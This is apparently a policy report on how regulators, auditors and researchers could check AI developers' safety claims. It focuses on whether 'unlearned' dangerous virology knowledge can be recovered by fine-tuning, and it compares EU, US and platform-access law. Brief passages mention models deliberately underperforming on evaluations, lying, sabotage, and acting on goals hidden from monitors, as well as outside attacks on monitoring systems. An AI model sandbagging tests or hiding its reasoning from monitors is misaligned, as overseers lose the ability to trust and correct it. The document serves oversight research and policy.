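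The invented developer in the Article 92 example had a model that fell from 80% to 26% on a test about dangerous viruses after unlearning. Suppose it also has an older model, on sale since early 2025, that scores 78% on the same test. The new model scores far below this reference. If the other conditions hold, the developer doesn't need an outside evaluator for biological risk, even though the test can't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. A lower score therefore makes it easier to avoid the evaluator who would check whether the score is misleading.

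A strict reader of the Code could reply that the developer should fine-tune the new model before scoring it. The benchmarks must follow the same rules as other evaluations, and those rules require serious efforts to bring out hidden abilities, for example by fine-tuning. A generally stronger model might also beat the old one on other relevant benchmarks, such as those for planning laboratory work, and lose the exemption. But the developer runs these tests and judges the results itself.

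Even when an outside evaluator is involved, it may never test the developer's unlearning claim. The Code ties the depth of testing for a safeguard to how much the developer's safety case relies on it. A developer that publicly announces successful unlearning but relies on filters in its safety case can therefore argue that only the filters need thorough testing. (Unlearning is not on the Code's list of example safeguards, although the list has a category for "other emerging" ones.) The Code also calls for evaluations to match the abilities of the relevant attackers. If customers cannot fine-tune the model, the developer can argue that jailbreaks are the relevant attack, in which case nobody outside the company would test whether the knowledge is gone.

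The AI Office would be able to see all this, because every developer has to send it a Model Report that justifies any exemption the developer used and describes the access evaluators received. If the report shows that an important claim rests on a quiz, the office can ask questions and eventually use its Article 92 powers. The Code therefore reveals missing tests fairly well but does much less to ensure that they are run.

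### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator who spent two weeks with an API and one who spent a year inside the company might both write that they "found no serious problems". Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state how much confidence it justifies. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far others can trust an audit's conclusion. The Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues instead describe what a tester can reach.

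| Level | Access to the model | Time and rough cost | What the audit can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions through an API, with logits and reasoning, and with filters on or off | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
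| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, some training data, and the ability to remove all safeguards | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, and the training data | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and significant safety gaps | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
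| AAL-4, very high | Everything above, with inspection of the weights and checks on the hardware | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat, or unknown flaws in the cryptography |

Access accumulates with each level and covers much more than the model. An AAL-2 auditor interviews staff in several departments and reads records of how the company made decisions. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any part of the company. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and several independent teams, because it is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

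An AAL-1 audit can cast doubt on an unlearning claim but can't settle it. The auditor gets logits but isn't guaranteed fine-tuning access, and takes most of the company's statements on trust. AAL-2 is the first level that seems to allow a recovery test, which checks whether fine-tuning brings the removed knowledge back. Auditors can remove the safeguards, use the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. This assumption matters less for unlearning claims than for others, because a company would find it hard to explain why the knowledge came back.

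Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their minimum would leave unlearning claims mostly unchecked. But the levels are for assessing a whole company, and checking a single claim requires less. A team that only wanted to know whether one model had lost its virology knowledge could combine the model access of AAL-2 with a much narrower scope. It could skip the interviews and decision records, so it would probably spend less than the million dollars in the table.

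In January 2026 they called AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They put AAL-3 at early 2027 and AAL-4 at late 2027 at best, and stressed that both dates and the costs were very uncertain.

### Laws and bills in the United States

American lawmakers have taken up auditing more readily than a government right to access model weights. Audits need fewer public employees, and the developer usually pays for them.

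The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require two kinds of audit. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over the previous three years, would hire a third party each year to check whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would also hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

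To get a licence, an IVO would submit its benchmarks and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hide a bad result. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That risk would give it a strong reason to ask for a proper test. But the bill would protect it from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe followed, so its licence would be the main thing it stood to lose.

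Both kinds of auditor would get timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information that is reasonably necessary. "Systems" could well include the model. The bill defines "model weight" but uses the term for matters such as theft and public release, not in the access clauses. An IVO that wanted to fine-tune a model would have to argue that this was reasonably necessary to judge the safeguards. If the developer refused, the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, and could refer the refusal to the Attorney General. The penalty is up to $1 million a day.

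The annual auditor would be in a weaker position. The developer could require the auditor to work on site and forbid it to copy or remove material. A recovery test would still be possible, but it needs a lot of computing power, and the bill, unlike the EU's Code, does not require the developer to supply any.

An IVO's work would also cover models that the developer uses only internally, so it could examine a model before customers get it. The European Commission may be unable to require such an early examination.

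Illinois already has an audit law, SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits begin a year later. They apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer hires the auditor. It must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes (Wilson Sonsini). The auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, and the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward (DLA Piper, 2026).

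California has started by regulating AI auditors. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the governor approved the bill on 9 September. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before SB 813 passed, defines a "covered audit" as a check of an AI system or model against state law or an "advanced safety standard". This definition is promising because it covers the model itself. But the two laws seem to determine who can call themselves a qualified auditor without requiring any developer to hire one.

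| Law or bill | Which developers | Who pays | Right to model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Revenue above $50 million and $1 billion of AI spending | The developer, which may not tie payment to the result | Implied at most, through "systems" |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of AI spending | The developer hires the verifier; regulations would cover conflicts of interest | Implied, with any material limit on access stated in the report |
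| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer hires the auditor and presumably pays | Only if the audit reasonably needs it |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Apparently none has to have an audit | Unclear, but probably whoever wants the audit | No clear right |

The Illinois audits may never begin. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for third-party auditing of catastrophic risks, including those in Illinois's SB 315. The federal law would require annual audits instead. The bill faces the same January deadline as the Senate bill, and if it lapses, Illinois keeps its law.

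### Checking the model or the paperwork

Critics of auditing worry that an auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without learning much about the model. The Illinois law is open to this objection. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act and of its internal controls, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes audits of "compliance programs". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives a more hopeful reading, in which auditors examine "model risks and mitigations". The narrower reading seems safer, since a developer in a dispute would rely on it. Under it, an auditor could still examine the safeguards, but mainly to see whether they match what the company has written down.

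How useful it is to audit an unlearning claim against the company's own framework depends on what the company promised there. If it committed to trying to recover the removed knowledge by fine-tuning before each release, the auditor can ask for the training runs and results, and can report that the company skipped the test or hid a failure. If it promised only a multiple-choice quiz, the auditor can confirm only that the company gave the model the quiz. The company passes either audit by doing what it promised, so it has a reason to promise the quiz.

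Brundage and colleagues defend examining a company's procedures because testing the model alone can mislead. A company might give evaluators one version and sell another, or loosen a filter the week after the test. It might protect its public service well but leave the weights poorly guarded. An auditor who knows who made each decision, and under what pressure, is more likely to notice these problems. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's.

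This argument is persuasive as a reason to do both, but less so as a defence of audits that may never examine the model itself. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act come closer to doing both, because they would judge whether safeguards are adequate and could tell a company that a quiz is not adequate evidence of unlearning. The objection hardly applies to the EU's Code, which requires tests of the model from the start. The Code's weaknesses are its exemptions and the developer's say over what access is appropriate.

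The conflict of interest created by payment is harder to fix. An evaluator that depends on fees from five or ten developers has reason to avoid a reputation for demanding awkward tests, even if no payment is tied to the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on how independent the licensed verifiers are, but developers would still choose and hire them.

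Regulators could deal with the quiz problem in the United States under the FRONTIER Act as drafted, and in Europe without a new law. The US bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could include a recovery test by an outsider whenever a company relies on unlearning. The EU Code's drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in the summer of 2027. That review could add a sentence excluding unlearned models from the "similarly safe" exemption unless an outsider had tried to recover the unlearned knowledge.

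## The case for a researchers' right of access, and what platform law shows

Auditors mostly check what their clients or the law require. Under the narrow reading of the Illinois audit law, for example, they check whether the developer followed its own plan. Academics and public-interest researchers choose their own questions and build their reputations by finding what others overlooked. Some people therefore want them to have a legal right of access. A researcher would get access by showing that she is qualified and has a sound research plan, whatever the company thinks of the project.

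Research on unlearning gives this view some support. Shone and Dunlap did not need permission to show that many "unlearned" models had kept their knowledge, because the models were public. Repeating the work on a closed model would require permission from the developer, which has little to gain from a study that might embarrass it.

Researchers who study social media had the same problem. They used to depend on platforms' voluntary schemes, which limited what they could study, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The digital-rights group CDT Europe (2023) argued that independent researchers need data to find out how platforms' risks affect society and which remedies are appropriate. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the main EU law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to such data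 and is the closest precedent for a right to test AI models.

### How a researcher gets non-public data

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of these services at about 25.

Article 40(4) covers data the public cannot see, such as records of what a platform recommended to its users. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. It is a "delegated act", in which the European Commission fills in the details of an existing law.

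Applicants must belong to a research organisation, such as a university, and declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project. They must disclose their funding and commit to publishing the results free of charge. Their plan must explain what data they want, why they need it, and how they will keep it secure. The project must study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or public security, or assess what platforms do to reduce those risks.

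A Digital Services Coordinator vets the application. Each EU country has one of these independent authorities. Researchers can apply through their own country's coordinator, but the coordinator where the platform has its EU base decides. For most large platforms, that is Coimisiún na Meán, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which is an order despite its name. The coordinator specifies in it when access must begin and end, and how the platform must provide it.

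The platform then has 15 days to ask for an amendment, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already deal with it. The delegated act's introductory notes say that commercial considerations are a reason to change the means of access, for example by adding security requirements, and should not lead to automatic refusal.

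A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and the mediation does not bind it.

| Step | Normal time limit |
|---|---|
| The coordinator assesses the application and issues the request | 80 working days |
| The platform asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| The coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
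| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

A dispute that used all of this time would last about 33 weeks. The coordinator can also extend the first step if it gives reasons, and either side can go to court. A delay that long may be tolerable for a study of how recommendations affect teenagers, but a developer could easily replace an AI model in that time.

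### Keeping the data safe

The coordinator chooses the means of access case by case. It can order the platform to send the data to the researchers through a suitable interface. For more sensitive data, it can require a "secure processing environment", a controlled computer system in which researchers can analyse the data but cannot take them away. Either the platform or a third party can run this environment.

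The operator has to minimise the risk of unauthorised copying, give each researcher a separate login, and keep logs so that someone can later check what the researchers did. It must also provide enough computing power for the project. The delegated act's notes add that platforms should not restrict the software researchers use for analysis, and should supply documents explaining the data.

These rules would suit access to model weights well, because a team could fine-tune a model in such an environment without holding a copy of the weights. The requirement to provide enough computing power would matter more than it does for platform data, because a recovery test may require dozens of training runs.

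### The route for public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers need this route because they can't study millions of posts by reading them one at a time. It is open to both academics and researchers at non-profit groups, and it has fewer conditions. However, researchers apply directly to the platform, which decides whether they meet those conditions.

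The two routes therefore differ in who chooses the researchers. A public authority controls access to the more sensitive data, while the companies control access to data that is already public.

### A slow start for the vetted route

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022. The public-data route has been in effect since 2023, but researchers had to wait three years after adoption for the procedure they needed to use the non-public-data route, which was set out in a delegated act that entered into force on 29 October 2025 (Communications Regulation Commission, *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*).

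Coimisiún na Meán published guidance in February 2026. When Matheson wrote about it, the regulator had issued no reasoned requests and had reportedly rejected one application. No later count appears to be public. The part of Article 40 that most resembles access to weights therefore has almost no track record.

Matheson expects the process to be difficult for everyone. The coordinator must judge the company's security concerns and the scientific value of the project. It must also monitor the researchers after they get the data, and it can withdraw access if they no longer meet the conditions. An authority that vetted researchers for access to AI models would have all these tasks, and would also need to understand fine-tuning and biological weapons.

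### X refused almost everyone

The public-data route has a longer record, and much of it concerns X, formerly Twitter. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to failures in researchers' access.

Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that, according to the decision, X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X was offering successful applicants only the equivalent of its "Pro" service, which anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

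The decision also limits the excuses a company can use to deny or delay access. X had turned researchers down when they could not prove that the data would serve only the study of systemic risks. The Commission rejected this test and treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay. It also found that qualified researchers may scrape public data (collect it automatically) without asking first. These points come from *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

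Researchers have also gone to court themselves, as when Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, sued X in Berlin for data on the Hungarian election. On 17 February 2026 the court ordered X to provide access without quota limits until 30 June. It held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own, which they can enforce where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case over the German election because it waited too long to sue. German courts expect anyone seeking an urgent order to act within a month or two.

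This kind of enforcement is attractive because researchers don't have to wait for a regulator to take up their case. But Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue platforms under the DSA alongside the Commission's enforcement, so the Berlin ruling may not settle the question.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems. According to *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026), X promised to reform its vetting, give researchers free access in generous volumes, and state explicitly in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data. Samuel doubts that the changes will last. In a tracker of researchers' applications to platforms, no applicant to X had received direct access.

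The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that the national coordinators' joint board also had doubts, finding the proposed changes partially adequate but the plan as a whole insufficient. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The deadline is therefore in January 2027, more than three years after researchers gained the right of access.

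### Meta, TikTok and incomplete data

On 24 October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. The Commission said it had now issued such findings on researchers' access to four platforms. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

TikTok made binding commitments that December, but they concerned its database of advertisements (Mondaq's *The EU Raises The Bar On Ad Transparency*). Meta's commitments, which became binding on 30 November 2026, concern how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The Commission also closed two parts of its investigation into Meta and continued others, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. It is unclear what happened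 to the finding on researchers' access. X is therefore the only one of the three companies known to have been fined over it.

Access can also fall short when a company grants it. Stravato Emes cites studies showing that platforms' research interfaces leave out about 50% of the content in Instagram's Explore feed and 25% of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts become inaccessible within weeks. Researchers found these gaps by comparing the interfaces with what users see, which is decent evidence that outsiders notice what a company's own account leaves out. She also cites an analysis of TikTok's compliance audit, in which the auditors could not verify whether the company had changed its systems during the evaluation.

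A researcher who tested an AI model through the developer's interface would have a similar worry about which model she had reached.

### The American bill

The United States has no equivalent law. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress did not pass either version. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would have reviewed research proposals, and platforms would have had to provide the data for those it approved. The bill would also have protected researchers from lawsuits for automatically collecting public data if they followed privacy safeguards.

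Having a science funder do the vetting makes some sense, because it already judges research plans. The DSA gives the job to national regulators, which know more about platforms but usually less about research. The United States has no such law, so American researchers still depend on what the companies' terms of service allow, and the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to deter them.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

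Platform data are sensitive mainly because they reveal personal information. A coordinator can reduce the privacy risk by removing names, combining records or providing a smaller sample. The DSA requires researchers to request only the data they need, so a team studying election posts in Hungary has no reason to receive private messages from Spain.

A recovery test can't be trimmed in this way. A team testing whether a model still has its virology knowledge needs the whole model, since nobody can cut out the relevant weights and be sure that the rest don't matter. If a researcher's copy leaks, whoever gets it gets all the model's capabilities, including programming and chemistry. The developer can't limit the damage by notifying the people affected, as it might after a leak of personal data.

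The number of researchers also matters more for model weights than for platform data. Teams studying a platform might each hold a different small part of its data, but teams running recovery tests would all need the same complete model. If each held a copy, every additional team would add to the risk that the model is leaked or stolen. This is a strong argument against sending weights to universities, but a much weaker one against letting researchers work in a secure environment, where extra teams would mostly add costs and accounts to monitor. How well such an environment can protect a model is a separate question.

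Even in a secure environment, if fine-tuning restores the knowledge, the test will have produced a version of the model that answers questions about dangerous viruses, and the operator would have to delete it. Article 40 requires researchers to publish their results, which would be harder here because a paper that explained exactly how to recover the knowledge could help an attacker who had stolen the weights.

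The DSA's vetting would be too light for this work. It checks whether applicants are independent and can protect the data, and a coordinator may take more time if sharing the data could threaten the EU's security. It does not routinely require a security clearance. Hungary's proposal for evaluators pre-cleared by governments suits dangerous models better, but it would exclude many academics, including foreign ones who might be among the best at breaking safeguards.

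Logging creates another conflict. The DSA requires the operator of a secure environment to log researchers' activity to detect misuse, but the EU's rules for evaluating AI models allow the Commission to have the developer switch off logging that could reveal the test questions. A third party could run the environment and withhold the logs from the developer. The DSA already allows third-party operators, though finding one with enough hardware for a frontier model would be difficult.

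A model is easier to study than a platform in one respect. Stravato Emes objects that platform data show what a system did but not how it affected people. An unlearning claim is about the model itself, so a researcher with sufficient access can examine the model directly and doesn't need to find out how it affected anyone.

The DSA's rule on commercial secrets also transfers well. Developers will rightly say that weights are among their most valuable secrets. Under the same rule, the authority would respond by requiring a more secure form of access, and secrecy alone would not stop the test.

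### Could researchers use Article 40 on ChatGPT?

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to Peers. Bruns calls the category odd but explains that ChatGPT now includes search functions and that the DSA has no category for large AI services. The DSA's special obligations begin four months after the company receives notice, so OpenAI's would start around December 2026. Vetted researchers will then be able to request non-public data about ChatGPT.

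It is doubtful that researchers could request the weights. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". She argues that platforms take advantage of this by treating data as ready-made sets of anonymous figures. A researcher could reply that weights are stored numbers and therefore data in the ordinary sense.

But the delegated act's examples are mostly records, such as what users saw, which posts a platform removed and how it tested new features. A recovery test requires much more than reading records, because researchers must run and alter the model. OpenAI could also argue that requesting the weights of a general-purpose model is disproportionate for a study of a search engine. Under Article 40(3), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, only regulators can make a company explain the design and testing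 of its algorithms, and even that provision does not mention handing over the algorithms.

Researchers have a better chance of getting OpenAI's records of how its filters performed. The delegated act's examples include data on content moderation systems and on tests of new features before release. For a project on a systemic risk, such as a threat to public health, the records could help show whether a filter works as well as the company claims. They would be less useful for checking an unlearning claim, because they would contain only the tests OpenAI chose to run.

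### What researchers have proposed for AI

Most proposals for researchers' access to AI models are less ambitious than a right to the weights. Many start with legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies' terms of service discourage safety research. A researcher who asks a model for weapon instructions to see whether it refuses looks just like a customer who wants the weapon. The company may suspend her account, and some researchers also fear a lawsuit.

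They ask developers for two commitments, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. This matters because a company can end a research project by closing an account, without going to court.

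They criticise existing access programmes in which the company chooses the researchers, partly because these programmes lack independence from the company's interests. They suggest letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, help decide whose accounts to protect. X's 4.7% acceptance rate somewhat supports their concern, although X is an extreme case and AI developers may well be more generous.

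These commitments would be voluntary, and they mainly protect people who use the public interface, so they would not make a recovery test possible.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined what kinds of access different research projects need. They used this to guide the design of "research APIs", interfaces that would let outsiders do deeper work while the weights stay with the developer. Such an interface could support recovery tests, but someone would still have to decide who may use it.

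The rule against retaliation in the EU's Code of Practice already provides part of a safe harbour. But if a developer turns down an academic as an evaluator, there is no authority like a Digital Services Coordinator that the academic can ask to issue a reasoned request.

A law could combine these parts. Suppose a university team wanted to test the invented developer's claim that its model had unlearned information about a group of dangerous viruses. A public authority would check the team's plan, funding and security, with help from biosecurity experts. If the developer objected that the weights were a trade secret, the authority would move the test to a secure environment. The team would run its recovery test and publish the scores, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. A safe harbour would protect the team from a lawsuit over the dangerous answers the test was meant to produce.

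The law would need much shorter deadlines than the DSA's. An authority could clear a few dozen researchers in advance, so that each application concerned only the project, and could aim to decide within weeks. This limit would exclude most of the people who might have a good idea for a test. The law could partly make up for this by broadly protecting anyone who tests the public interface in good faith, since such testing doesn't put the weights at risk.

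## The case for access that developers grant on their own terms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Less than five weeks later, by 15 October, six people from METR had office space and computers there, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. By comparison, researchers who wanted non-public data from online platforms waited three years for the EU to write the procedure. Four months after the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, it had not announced any evaluations.

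Speed is probably the best argument for letting developers grant access on their own terms. Supporters of this approach agree that outsiders should check safety claims, but they want the developer to choose those outsiders and negotiate what each can see, how long they have and what they can publish.

### Why the developer might choose better

A regulator has to find out which model versions and tools a company has before it can request them. In the invented Article 92 case, the Commission had to name each one it wanted. The developer's staff would already know which of these exist and who looks after them, and an evaluator who works beside them can ask. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who made them.

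Access granted on a developer's own terms could be more useful for checking an unlearning claim than a copy of the weights, if it includes records of the developer's own tests. Someone with only a copy can try to recover the knowledge, but can't see whether the developer had already recovered it before announcing that it was unlearned.

Developers can also say that the deepest access is often unnecessary. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by simulating audits. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model each one could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They then measured how well the auditors did on three tasks:

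- To estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
- To catch a developer that had swapped in the model's response to a different input, access to the model's internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four language models, seeing one hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the model's computation) was crucial, and more queries and a larger auditor helped modestly.

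More access did not always help the auditors with kinds of lies they had not trained on, though using a larger auditor still did. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor and a company can sometimes substitute one resource for another, for example by agreeing on more computing power instead of more access.

This supports matching access to the task, but a regulator can do that too, and the EU's rules already require access to be appropriate to the evaluation. The experiment also doesn't cover unlearning. Its auditors only read the model's outputs or internal states, whereas a recovery test has to alter the model, and extra queries are not an obvious substitute for fine-tuning.

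### What developers want to keep secret

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to a few evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

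Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to competitors, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Watching the teams would let the developer see the test questions, which the EU's rules on logging try to prevent.

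An independent review supports the claim that these secrets are valuable. METR examined what Anthropic removed from the public version of a 2025 risk report, including technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that publishing these details would plausibly help competitors and judged that the redactions struck a reasonable balance.

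That is a good argument against publishing the details, but a weaker one against a legal right of inspection, because an inspector can see a secret without publishing it. An evaluator running a recovery test also needs few of these secrets. They can fine-tune the model through an interface and see how its scores change without knowing how many chips trained it or what the training recipe was. If anything, six people with desks and internal tools will learn more of a company's secrets than an expert legally limited to a fine-tuning interface. Checking that a developer filtered its training data is harder to do without exposing secrets, because the filtering method is one of them.

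The weights are a special case because anyone who steals them has the product itself. But a test on the developer's own servers can be run without copying them.

### Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic divides its outside evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
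| Second | More information | Anything, apart from redactions that Anthropic requires and the evaluator may criticise publicly | No organisation named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

The third tier makes METR's six researchers "embedded evaluators". Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they have internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The exceptions are customers' data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together.

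Anthropic's published terms don't mention the weights. The six can presumably run models as well as read documents, since they need to test models to assess risk. But they seem unlikely to work on the weights directly. A weights file normally shows how many layers a model has and how large they are, so anyone who could open it would learn much of the architecture that Anthropic wants to withhold.

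The exclusion would not rule out a recovery test. A fine-tuning tool can hide the architecture and still let the user train the model on virology and check what knowledge returns. If Anthropic's risk teams have such a tool, METR may have it too. Anthropic could easily confirm this, and outsiders would learn much more about the arrangement than they can from the phrase "employee-like access".

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, freedom to publish and enough access, including to information about how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work. But Anthropic can stop first-tier evaluators from publishing. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

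The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, is supposed to test safeguards and attack models to find their weaknesses, so its work may come closer to testing robustness claims than METR's has. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. When they announced the partnership in September, they had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report, and in October Anthropic still said that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage. Accenture also does other business with Anthropic, which raises a question about its independence.

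### OpenAI, the accord and the government institutes

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. OpenAI has also said that the developer and the outside assessor should agree on the scope and the access before testing begins, and disclose the methods and any conflicts of interest. It thinks the assessor should control the findings, while the developer protects sensitive information.

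This would keep the evaluation orderly, but an assessor who has to agree on the scope in advance can't easily follow up on an unexpected finding. Since making its promise, OpenAI has let outsiders attack one of its internal monitoring systems. It is unclear whether any outside assessor works at OpenAI on terms like those METR has at Anthropic.

In late September, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures. In one, companies promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", and it has no rules for how those reviews should work. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring an auditor who reads its procedures but never examines a model.

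OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily given models to CAISI, the US government's testing centre, since 2024, and in 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same. The Next Web reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never seen. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can look for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute tried and failed to get the EU to name such versions in its regulation.

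The UK's AI Security Institute also works by agreement with developers, and it tested Claude Mythos Preview while the European Commission had no access to the model. The two institutes' tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters checked robustness claims without a new law. There is no public sign that either institute has tried to recover unlearned knowledge from a closed model.

### What outsiders have found

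METR has published the most work of this kind. Its *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, along with tests of new models and two attacks on monitoring systems. It does not list a recovery test on a closed model.

In the first review, METR assessed an Anthropic report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. METR read the full report, an internal critique of it and samples of test data, then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and followed up in writing and in interviews. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. For example, it thought a model might act on bad goals without writing them down where a monitor could see them.

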